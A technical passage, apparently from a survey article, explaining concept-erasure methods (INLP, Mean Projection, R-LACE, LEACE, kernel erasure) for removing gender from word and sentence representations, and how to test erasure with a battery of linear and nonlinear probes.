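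Classification and erasure require different directions. The classifier is more accurate when it relies less on the noisy dimension, but the groups' means differ as much in that dimension as in the other, so removing the classifier's direction leaves part of the difference in place. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point for linear regression. If the rows of X are the vectors and y holds the labels, the best predictor's direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction to remove is Xᵀy. In the example, these are (4, 1) and (1, 1), up to length. Ravfogel, the first author of both papers, later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the 2022 paper began as an attempt to prove that INLP is optimal, which "turned out to be not true for classification problems".

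The 2022 method, R-LACE, trains a linear classifier against a projection that can remove only a fixed number of directions. On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered linear gender accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP was still above chance after removing 20. The difference was greater on BERT's vectors of biographies, where the majority baseline was 53.5%. Gender accuracy there was 99.3% before any removal, 52.5% after R-LACE removed one direction and 99.0% after INLP removed one. INLP reached 53.2% after removing 100 directions, but profession accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. Removing one direction with R-LACE left profession accuracy at 78.9%.

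These results change how to interpret the earlier finding that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. One can train that many mutually perpendicular classifiers, each predicting gender to some degree, but most of them may only be detecting what earlier rounds left of a single difference of means. In the example, that difference has length 2.83, and the first round leaves a remainder of length 1.46, which is enough for the next classifier to detect.

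### Mean Projection

The difference between class means can be computed and removed directly, without a classifier. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this method Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They average the vectors in each class, subtract one average from the other, and project out the resulting direction. This takes one projection for two classes and k − 1 for k classes.

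One criticism of INLP concerns the linear SVM it usually trains. An SVM finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends on the points near the boundary. Points deep inside each class have little or no influence, though they may be the majority. Two datasets with the same outline therefore give the same direction, even if the projection mixes the classes well in one and leaves them largely separate in the other.

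*LEACE* (2023), which introduces another linear erasure method, proves that linear guardedness, defined by loss instead of accuracy, holds exactly when the class means are equal. For any linear score and any convex loss, replacing each person's score with the average score for that person's gender cannot raise the average loss. If the class means are equal, the two average scores are also equal, so the replacement is a constant guess. No linear classifier can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant guess. Conversely, a post by the research group EleutherAI shows that any weight vector pointing even partly along the difference of means beats a constant guess once it has a suitable scale and threshold. INLP must therefore continue until none of that difference is left.

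Haghighatkhah and colleagues nevertheless warn that Mean Projection can work poorly, since a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. Both statements are correct, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues count misclassifications, and a linear classifier can have high accuracy even when the class means are equal. Suppose each representation is one number, with all women at 0, two thirds of the men at −1 and one third at +2. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant output. But with equally many women and men, the rule "male if below −0.5" classifies all the women and two thirds of the men correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

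Their alternative, Tukey Median Projection, replaces each mean with a central point that outliers cannot move far. Computing it takes a lot of processing in hundreds of dimensions, so they did not run it. Its guarantee is also weak. With two classes of 7,500 words and 300 dimensions, it ensures only that every linear classifier makes at least 25 mistakes. They prove that for some datasets no single projection could ensure more, so any stronger result depends on favorable data.

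Projection works well on the GloVe vectors. One Mean Projection reduced linear accuracy on male-biased and female-biased words to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. A round may remove several directions if the classifier also has to recognise neutral words, which could explain the apparent conflict with the 2022 finding that 20 directions were too few. For biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed one direction for each of the 28 professions.

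### What INLP did to GloVe

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds with an SVM that distinguished male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. Each round could remove up to three directions, so the projection may have removed as many as 105 of the 300 dimensions. This run reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the two gendered classes from 100% to 49.3%.

They also tested whether learning the directions works better than picking them by hand. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "mother" and "father". Hand-picked pairs miss much of what a classifier can find. But the comparison may be uneven, because ten rounds with the three-class SVM could remove up to 30 directions.

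In the clustering test, k-means sorted the 2,000 most male-biased and 2,000 most female-biased words into two groups. The V-measure, which is 100% when the groups match the gender labels perfectly and 0% when they don't match at all, dropped from 100% to 0.31%. This result looks far better than Gonen and Goldberg's results for earlier methods, but it adds little evidence beyond the linear probe, because two-group k-means also separates words with a flat boundary.

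The association tests and word-similarity scores also improved, for reasons that turned out to have less to do with gender. After INLP, the three WEAT associations that Gonen and Goldberg had tested were no longer significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). On SimLex-999, which tests how well similarities between word vectors match people's ratings, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This surprised Ravfogel and colleagues, since a projection can only lose information. They suggested that many words have a gender component that doesn't affect how people judge similarity.

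Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this idea by removing random directions, chosen mostly from those in which the vectors vary a lot:

| Treatment of the GloVe vectors | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| Mean Projection | 0.385 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

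Random projections alone account for well over half of the gain, so most of it comes from having fewer dimensions. The WEAT scores followed a similar pattern. Mean Projection reduced the career–family score from 0.738 to 0.173 and INLP reduced it to 0.008, but Mean Projection followed by random projections reached about the same level as INLP on average. For science and art, INLP's score was −0.310, so the association had reversed, which could not be seen from the p-value alone.

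Those extra projections also had the drawback of changing more of the words' nearest neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and saw no harmful change. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted that INLP had replaced 43 of these 120 neighbours and Mean Projection had replaced 8. Some replacements are only misspellings. The neighbours of "initial" were "subsequent", "prior" and "following" before INLP and "intial", "inital" and "subsequent" afterwards.

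INLP can do much more damage when the attribute has many classes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT to test whether its word predictions would get worse. For a set of 45 word classes, INLP used 765 projections on vectors of 768 numbers, and prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. The same number of random projections lowered accuracy to 4.9%, so the drop under INLP can't show whether BERT uses grammatical information. Mean Projection used 45 projections and lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while 45 random ones left it at 93.9%. Binary gender needs far fewer directions, but the same control takes little compute there. INLP is still widely used. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning Mean Projection or LEACE.

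INLP's weakest result was on Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test. For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours was 0.852 before INLP and still 0.734 afterwards. Mean Projection reached 0.745, if Haghighatkhah and colleagues' figure of 74.5% is a correlation (they also print the two INLP correlations as percentages). Hard debiasing produced a slightly larger drop, but on different vectors.

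Ravfogel and colleagues did not claim that their method would remove this pattern. They point out that "chemist" may still be classed as male based on its neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific professions that used to lean male. Whether this is gender or topic, the original labels can still be partly recovered from the vectors. Words with the same label can form many small groups, scattered so that no flat boundary separates male from female. A linear classifier then fails, but a classifier based on each word's neighbours can succeed, and so can an MLP like the one that recovered these labels.

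## What a linear guarantee covers, and what nonlinear classifiers recover

INLP removes one direction after another until linear classifiers stop beating the majority baseline. R-LACE and LEACE need far fewer directions, and for binary gender one is usually enough. But an MLP can often still recover gender after either method. Linear guardedness requires only that men's and women's vectors have the same average, so the two groups can still differ in other ways.

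### R-LACE: a game against a linear classifier

Ravfogel and colleagues designed R-LACE to choose directions by how badly linear classifiers do without them. They set up a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min_θ max_P Σ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here xₙ is the nth representation, zₙ is its gender label, and ℓ is the loss, which penalises wrong and low-confidence predictions. Training alternates between changing θ to lower the loss and changing P to raise it. Changing P in small steps is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages, which makes the game easier to solve. The final matrix is close to a true projection.

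The set-up resembles Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training, except that the encoder stays frozen and only the projection can change. Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two approaches on biographies. They fine-tuned BERT to predict professions and then removed one direction with R-LACE. Gender accuracy fell from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to the baseline of 53.5%, while profession accuracy stayed at 85.1%. When they instead fine-tuned BERT against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy ended close to chance, but new classifiers still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

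They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small face photographs, where the effect is visible. Removing one direction gave every face something like sunglasses, which brought a linear classifier for "glasses" to within a point of the baseline.

Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game exactly for linear regression. For logistic regression, R-LACE has to search for a solution step by step, whereas LEACE computes one directly.

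### The theorem behind LEACE

*LEACE* proves that gender is linearly guarded exactly when the average representation vector for men, μ₁, equals the average for women, μ₀. Linearly guarded means that no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction.

For cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, one can see this from the gradient. A linear score b + w · x becomes the best constant guess when w = 0 and b corresponds to the probability p. At that point the gradient with respect to w is

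E[(p − Z)X] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is zero exactly when the means are equal, and because cross-entropy is convex in w, no other w can then do better.

The two groups have equal means exactly when every number in the vector is uncorrelated with gender, because the covariance between a number and the label is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' averages for that number. The means are also equal exactly when every linear score has the same average for men and women, which *LEACE* calls statistical parity. That term often refers to decisions rather than scores, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions.

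### The LEACE formula

Suppose an erasure map has the form r(x) = Px + b. It changes the difference between the means from μ₁ − μ₀ to P(μ₁ − μ₀), so it guards gender exactly when P sends μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. Mean Projection meets this condition. So do countless other maps, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE is the map that meets it with the smallest average squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². For any number of classes, its formula is

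r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ_XZ} W (x − E[X]).

The symbols mean the following:

- E[X] is the average of all the representations.
- Σ_XX is their covariance matrix.
- Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in the vector and the labels, with one column per class.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if one exists.
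- W⁺ undoes the whitening.
- P_{WΣ_XZ} is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, which span the directions that separate the class means after whitening.

The map centres and whitens x, picks out the part that lies along those directions, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it from x. Fitting the map requires only averages and covariances, which can be computed in one pass through the labelled data.

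For two classes the formula becomes simpler. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀ and assume that Σ_XX has an inverse. Then

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ)] δ.

LEACE thus moves every vector along the difference of means. The number in square brackets determines how far each vector moves, and it is the score of a standard linear classifier whose weights point along Σ_XX⁻¹δ.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the men's mean was (1, 1), the women's was (−1, −1), and the second number was noisier than the first. The best classifier used the direction (4, 1), and LEACE gives

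r(x) = x − ((4x₁ + x₂) / 5) (1, 1).

Both group means move to (0, 0). The table compares this with the other two methods.

| Method | Average squared change | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | 2.65 | 64.5% |
| Mean Projection | 4.5 | 50% |
| LEACE | 3.6 | 50% |

One round of INLP changes the vectors less, but it leaves part of the difference between the means. LEACE removes the whole difference and changes the vectors less than Mean Projection does.

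### Why LEACE changes the vectors least

INLP and Mean Projection both use orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point in a given subspace. These are not necessarily the least harmful way to erase information, because the theorem determines only which directions P must send to zero, not the subspace where the erased vectors should lie.

*LEACE* illustrates this with vectors of two numbers. The first, X₁, is −1 or +1 at random and is independent of the label Z, which is also −1 or +1. The second is X₂ = X₁ + Z. An orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, which changes it by an average squared amount of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, the part of it that does not depend on Z, and the average squared change is only 1. Neither result carries any information about Z.

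The general proof treats each number in the vector separately. Its new value must be a linear combination of the old numbers and uncorrelated with the label. If covariance is the dot product between random variables, "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular", so the permitted value closest to the old one is a perpendicular projection. The best choice for one number does not affect the best choice for another. LEACE therefore remains optimal even if changes to some numbers count more than changes to others, and for every distance that comes from an inner product.

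LEACE changes the vectors less than Mean Projection does, but for two classes it removes the same information. Both methods map two vectors to the same output exactly when the vectors differ by a multiple of δ, so a linear map can turn either method's output into the other's. The first layer of an MLP can learn such a map, so a well-trained MLP should recover about as much gender information after LEACE as after Mean Projection.

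The smaller change matters when later layers were trained on vectors like the originals. *LEACE* tests this on language models by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer. Fitting starts with the first layer because each edit changes the input to later layers. In LLaMA 7B, an older model from Meta, the loss was 0.69 bits per byte before erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a method that uses orthogonal projections. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Since both methods removed all linear information about parts of speech, much of the increase in loss under SAL must have come from how it changed the vectors.

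LEACE can lengthen some vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some of these experiments, the vectors grew from layer to layer until the model produced no valid output. Mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection fixed this, and the mixture still guards the attribute.

On frozen BERT representations of biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance by removing one direction. R-LACE came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long. With LEACE, the existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and retraining it raised accuracy to 78.1%. INLP did not reach chance with a comparably small change.

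The guarantee is exact only for the vectors used to fit the map. He and colleagues point out that it does not automatically hold on unseen data, where the group means will usually differ slightly. If the labels are available at the time of use, an even smaller edit is to subtract the average of each person's group from their vector and add back the overall average. This edit can't be used on new biographies whose authors' gender is unknown.

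### What equal means leave behind

Suppose a dataset has as many women as men, and one number in the representation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for both genders, but with variance 1 for women and 9 for men. The means are already equal, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged.

Men's values are more spread out, so a value far from zero in either direction suggests a man. The two distributions have equal density where x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. Guessing "male" when |x| is above that threshold and "female" when it is below is correct for 88% of women and 60% of men, or 74% overall.

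This rule is not linear, since it needs two cut-off points. But a linear rule with the single threshold "male if x is above 1.57" still classifies 94% of women and 30% of men correctly, so its accuracy is 62%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, not accuracy. A linear score that rises with x fits the men far above zero but makes confident mistakes on those far below it. Cross-entropy penalises these mistakes heavily, and the best slope is zero. Logistic regression would therefore give everyone a 50% probability of being male, while a direct search for the best threshold would find the one with 62% accuracy.

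Linear accuracy can be even higher when the distributions are lopsided. In the earlier example, it reached 83% despite equal means. Anyone who claims linear guardedness should therefore specify whether they mean loss or accuracy.

The difference also affects decisions. If an employer used the normally distributed number as a score and interviewed everyone above 1.57, 30% of men but only 6% of women would get an interview, even though both groups have the same average score.

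The gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers can grow quickly as dimensions are added. Suppose the representation has ten independent numbers of this kind. Any weighted sum of them is still normally distributed with mean 0 for both groups, and its variance for men is still nine times that for women, so a linear classifier still can't exceed 62% accuracy. A rule that adds up the ten squares and compares the total with 24.7 is right 99% of the time.

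An MLP can easily find such patterns. A common type of hidden unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If one such unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|, and the output layer only has to apply a threshold.

### What MLPs found in word vectors

The same gap appears in real word vectors. After INLP, an MLP reached 85.0% accuracy on the GloVe vectors, while an RBF-kernel SVM stayed at chance. Ravfogel and colleagues called this result interesting but did not explain it.

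When Ravfogel and colleagues later introduced R-LACE, they repeated the test after removing one direction from the GloVe vectors. This time both the MLP and the RBF-kernel SVM were right more than 90% of the time. The SVM's earlier failure therefore cannot be due to a general weakness of that type of classifier.

These results also suggest a disadvantage of removing as few directions as possible. INLP may have removed as many as 105 directions, and some of them probably held information that an MLP could have used. R-LACE removed only enough to keep linear classifiers from recovering gender and left the other 299 directions unchanged, which is good for utility but also preserves nonlinear gender information.

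### Erasing gender in a kernel's feature space

If gender also shows in squares and products of a vector's entries, one could compute those first and then erase gender from them linearly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tried this with kernels. A kernel κ(x, y) measures how similar two vectors are and equals the dot product of two longer vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(y), whose entries are usually nonlinear functions of the original entries. For a single number, the kernel (xy + 1)² corresponds to Φ(x) = (x², √2 x, 1). A linear classifier on Φ(x) can use x², so it can tell apart two groups that differ only in spread.

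Their method first computes an approximate Φ(x) of 1,024 numbers for each GloVe vector. It then runs the R-LACE game on these longer vectors and removes one direction. Finally, because users need vectors in the original format, it trains a neural network to produce 300-number vectors whose Φ is close to the erased version.

The second step worked almost perfectly. A linear classifier on the erased Φ vectors reached 50.59% accuracy, and always guessing the majority class would give 50.58%. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the final 300-dimensional vectors. The first column below shows results for classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the erasure, and the other columns show results for a fixed set of stronger classifiers.

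| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

After purely linear erasure, the stronger classifiers recovered gender with 93% to 98% accuracy. The paper's introduction reports over 99%, but in the detailed results that is the accuracy before any erasure.

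The rows are almost identical, so erasing with a nonlinear kernel hid gender from these classifiers hardly better than linear erasure did. Even changing the settings within one type of kernel was enough to make gender recoverable again. The sigmoid kernel lowered some of the figures slightly, but a linear classifier could then recover gender with 65% accuracy, compared with 54% after linear erasure.

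Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Other classifiers can use nonlinear patterns in the same features. Suppose a value x is −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half, while for women it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both groups have the same average x and the same average x², so linear erasure on the features x and x² changes nothing. But the rule "male if |x| is within 0.01 of 1" classifies all men and 99% of women correctly.

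Protection against the same kernel was also uneven. With the RBF kernel, where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, accuracy was 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at 0.15 and 89% at 0.2. These GloVe vectors all had length one, and for such vectors an RBF kernel with a small γ is close to a linear function of their dot product. The best results may therefore come from kernels that were already nearly linear. Erasure had succeeded on the Φ vectors at every setting, so the information must have survived either the approximation of Φ or the conversion back to 300 numbers. The conversion had an average relative error of only 1.8%.

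A similar effect can make a weak classifier look like a strong test. A sigmoid-kernel SVM stayed at 49% after every type of erasure, which surprised Ravfogel and colleagues. Its kernel was tanh(0.01 x · y), which for vectors of length one differs from 0.01 x · y by less than one part in 10,000, so the classifier was effectively linear.

The word-association test also did not detect the remaining gender information. The association between gendered names and science or art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 after every kind of erasure and was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.08). On the same vectors, the MLP recovered gender with 97% accuracy.

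### Tests on four text encoders

The tests on GloVe use labels that come from the vectors themselves, so we can learn little about people from them. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four encoders (DistilBERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5) to predict occupation from biographies, then applied INLP, R-LACE and LEACE to each encoder's final representations. For R-LACE, they tried removing 1 to 500 directions, or up to 300 for T5, which has shorter vectors.

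They then trained two kinds of probe for gender, logistic regression and an MLP with a hidden layer of 128 units. They chose the MLP's learning rate on separate validation data and averaged the results over five runs. R-LACE and LEACE hid gender well from logistic regression, but the MLPs could still recover it.

The MLPs may have predicted gender partly by first working out a person's occupation. In this dataset, guessing the more common gender in each occupation is right 62% of the time. An encoder has to keep this information to predict occupation well, so Jourdan and colleagues treat 62%, rather than the majority baseline, as the lowest gender accuracy one can expect without harming the task. Even a linear occupation classifier can pass on gender information if a second classifier uses its output probabilities, as *LEACE* notes.

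These texts contain clues to gender other than occupation. Jourdan and colleagues replaced first names with "Sam" and neutralised pronouns and other explicitly gendered words. A RoBERTa model trained on the edited biographies still predicted gender with 90% accuracy, compared with 99% on the originals. Erasure therefore has to remove many weak clues, and an encoder may not represent all of them linearly.

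### Is linear protection enough?

Ravfogel and colleagues claim only linear protection for INLP. They write that "the attributes are not protected under non-linear classifiers", and they repeat the warning for R-LACE. They designed INLP for a network whose last layer is linear. If the erasure map sits directly before that layer, the layer cannot compute |x| or a product of two numbers. For this network, it therefore doesn't matter that an MLP could have found gender in the same vectors. In an experiment on the sentiment of tweets, their classifier was an MLP, so they applied INLP to its hidden layer, with only the linear output layer after it.

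This argument holds for the scores, but Ravfogel and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the last layer "cannot take Z into account". As the interview example shows, a linear score with a cut-off can treat two groups very differently even if their means are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues do acknowledge that INLP is not designed to ensure any particular measure of fairness.

Jourdan and colleagues object that a fair model should not be able to predict the protected attribute, either linearly or nonlinearly. They criticise earlier work for judging erasure mainly by linear classifiers. Many systems have several layers after the point of erasure, and those layers can combine the numbers nonlinearly. Jourdan and colleagues use an MLP to predict occupation from erased vectors because they see no guarantee that a linear classifier is enough for the task. An organisation that shares its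 vectors also cannot control which classifiers other people train on them.

Erasing at every layer, as in the parts-of-speech experiment, partly answers the point about later layers. If one layer computes the attribute nonlinearly and outputs it in linear form, the next erasure removes it. The large rise in loss also suggests that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded information. But these models were trained without erasure, and *LEACE* leaves open whether a model trained with it would learn to encode the attribute entirely nonlinearly.

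Whether linear protection is enough therefore depends on who or what uses the vectors. A linear test is appropriate for a fixed system with a single linear layer after the erasure map, provided that someone also checks the system's decisions. If the vectors go to further layers or to other people, passing a linear test doesn't show that the gender information is gone.

There is also a practical reason to stop at linear protection, since nothing stronger may be achievable. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without destroying the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. The conjecture may hold for a guarantee against all classifiers, but on real data, recent methods come much closer to nonlinear protection than the kernel methods of 2022 did.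 After Simai and colleagues applied their nonlinear erasure to *Bias in Bios*, an MLP, an RBF-kernel SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier all came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority baseline for gender, while profession accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%.

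## Setting up the probe on a frozen encoder

The strength of the evidence from a near-baseline result like Simai and colleagues' depends on how the experimenters trained the classifiers, how many versions they tried and how many people they tested them on. A probe may fail only because it is a bad probe, so in a fair test the experimenters try hard to find one that succeeds, and they rule out successes unrelated to gender.

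### Fixing the vectors and dividing the data

The tester first freezes the encoder, the erasure map and any rescaling of the vectors by running every text through them once, with all training-time randomness switched off, and saving the output. Probes train on the saved vectors and cannot change them. The saved vectors should be the ones that the next layer or an outside user will receive.

The tester should also know how the map works. An invertible map removes no information, because anyone who knows the map can recover the original vectors. Simai and colleagues demonstrate this with toxicity. Fresh probes predicted toxicity from a language model's unaltered vectors with 86.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. After an invertible method matched the means and covariances of the vectors for toxic and non-toxic texts, fresh probes reached only 71.3%, but they reached 84.9% once the experimenters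 inverted the map. Probes reached 77.1% on vectors from Simai and colleagues' own method, which has no inverse, so without the inversion test that method would have seemed to remove less information than the invertible one.

The protocol needs four separate sets of data:

1. fitting data for the erasure map
2. training data for the probes
3. tuning data for choosing the probes' settings and picking the best probe
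4. test data for measuring that probe at the end

The data used to fit the map should be separate from the data used for the probe, because the map can remove gender more completely from the data it was fitted on than from new data. With LEACE, a linear probe trained on the fitting data can't learn to predict gender, but one trained on data from new people may pick up a small remaining difference in group means. Similarly, Elazar and Goldberg's newly trained race classifier did better on tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training.

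Choosing the best probe on separate tuning data and then testing it once on the test set avoids an inflated score. If ten probes have the same true accuracy and make independent errors, the highest of their ten test scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, which is 1.7 percentage points with 2,000 test people.

For *Bias in Bios*, Ravfogel and colleagues used 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. A tester could fit the map on half of the training set, train probes on the other half, tune them on the development set and use the test set only at the end. All texts by or about one person should be in the same set. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the person, as probably happened with Elazar and Goldberg's gender data.

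### Training a battery of probes

Each probe is trained from scratch on the frozen vectors. Several families of probes are necessary because each can miss information that another detects. Simai and colleagues' results on tweets show this even for a single erasure method. On DIAL-Mention, where the majority baseline for race was 50.1%, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% and a four-layer MLP only 52.9%. On DIAL-Sentiment, where the baseline was 63.1%, the MLP reached 64.1% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 62.4%.

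A reasonable set of probes includes logistic regression, MLPs with one, two and five hidden layers, an RBF-kernel SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each should be tried with several settings. For the SVM, the most important setting is γ, since a large γ lets the boundary fit closely around small clusters of examples. Akbari and colleagues include a large γ as a rough test of whether the two groups' vectors overlap at all.

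The details of training matter as much as the type of probe. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train their MLPs for at most 20 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.0001. Simai and colleagues allow up to 200 passes, with a learning rate 30 times as high. A tester should keep training until accuracy on the tuning data stops rising, and try more than one learning rate.

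MLPs start from random weights, so the same design can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Saillenfest and Lemberger average the accuracy of five runs, which suits a comparison of methods but can hide leakage. If three runs reach 54%, 54% and 60%, the average is only 56%. The tester should evaluate the probe from the 60% run on the test data.

The profession classifier that measures utility can also serve as a gender probe. It predicts a person's profession from the erased vector, and the tester then guesses the more common gender in that profession. According to Jourdan and colleagues, this guess is right 62% of the time when it is based on the true profession. Simai and colleagues report a profession accuracy of about 75% after erasure. If the classifier's errors were unrelated to gender, the two-step guess would be right about 59% of the time (0.75 × 62% + 0.25 × 50%), which is more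 than any of Simai and colleagues' probes achieved. An eraser can lower this figure only if the remaining profession errors depend on gender, and this check would show whether they do in almost no computing time.

Anyone who claims that gender is hidden within each profession must also run the battery within professions, where the test sets are smaller. A quarter of *Bias in Bios* holds about 29,600 professors but only 350 rappers. The 95% margin of error is at most 0.6 points for professors and about 5 points for rappers.

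### Reference points

An accuracy of 56% after erasure is hard to interpret by itself, so the tester needs to run the same probes, with the same tuning, on several other versions of the data.

If a probe can't detect gender before erasure, its failure afterwards is weak evidence that the erasure worked. Saillenfest and Lemberger's MLPs reached 99.4% when predicting gender from BERT's untouched vectors for biographies.

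Untouched vectors are an easy test for a probe battery, because even a linear classifier passes it. Vectors whose linear gender information has been erased with LEACE are a harder test, since the information that remains is nonlinear, but Saillenfest and Lemberger's MLPs still reached 98.6% on them. A battery that scores near the baseline on these vectors is too weak to support any claim about nonlinear erasure.

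The tester should compute the majority baseline on the test set itself. Akbari and colleagues give 53.7% for *Bias in Bios*, while Saillenfest and Lemberger give 53.5% for their version. The 0.2-point difference is a third of the smallest excess that Simai and colleagues report.

In the shuffled-label test, the tester assigns each person a random gender, keeps it the same across all of that person's texts, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best probe. Accuracy should be near the baseline. If it is clearly higher, the probes may be recognising people who appear in more than one set. Repeating the test several times also shows how well the best of many probes does by luck.

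Shuffling the labels also helps with a test that Akbari and colleagues recommend. They tracked a five-layer MLP's accuracy on its own training examples, which fell to nearly chance as erasure progressed. If a flexible classifier can't fit even its training examples, the two groups' vectors probably overlap. But Akbari and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible classifier can fit almost any finite sample in a high-dimensional space. With shuffled labels, the same MLP can fit its training data only by memorising the labels, so higher training accuracy on the real labels suggests that some real pattern is left.

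Erasure often reduces the number of dimensions, and vectors with fewer dimensions can hold less information of any kind, including gender. Simai and colleagues' method, for example, turns BERT's 768 numbers into 512. A random projection of equal rank controls for this. It maps the original vectors to 512 dimensions, and the same gender and profession probes are then run on the result. If the results are similar to the eraser's, the eraser has done no more than discard dimensions.

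There is little direct evidence from this control for gender probes. Ravfogel and colleagues came closest when they compared ten rounds of INLP with ten hand-picked directions, rather than random ones. Rank alone doesn't determine the result. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, with their own method LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the two groups' distributions match. KRaM's vectors had a rank of 593, and LEOPARD's had a rank of 150. Gender accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.4% and 55.9%, but profession accuracy was 51.4% after KRaM and 65.5% after LEOPARD.

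### Why absence calls for the strongest probe

Suppose a probe outputs a probability q(z | x) for each gender z, given a vector x. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q for the true labels, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty about gender, H(Z | X). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this to derive a lower bound on the mutual information:

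I(X; Z) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy of the probe.

The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe makes this difference smaller, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

Accuracy gives a similar bound. By Fano's inequality, if a probe has error rate e, at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about gender remain, where h(e) is the entropy of a binary variable with probabilities e and 1 − e. Gender in *Bias in Bios* has an entropy of 0.996 bits. An accuracy of 99.4% on untouched vectors therefore means that they contain at least 0.94 bits of gender information. After Simai and colleagues' erasure, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy of 56.8% means that at least 0.009 bits are left. Both figures are lower bounds, and adding more probes can raise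 them but can't give an upper bound.

Many researchers had preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction, arguing that if a probe predicts a label from a vector, the information must have been in the vector. This is the right view for erasure, because an employer's software that works out applicants' gender does no less harm when the calculation is complicated.

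The same argument makes a positive result on unmodified vectors rather unsurprising. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about any property as the text does, and the remaining question is how easily a classifier can extract it.

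### When a restricted probe is the better choice

A researcher who asks whether a model represents gender in an accessible form has a good reason to limit the probe. Xu and colleagues give this idea a precise form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a family V of classifiers and ask how much a vector helps the best classifier in that family:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

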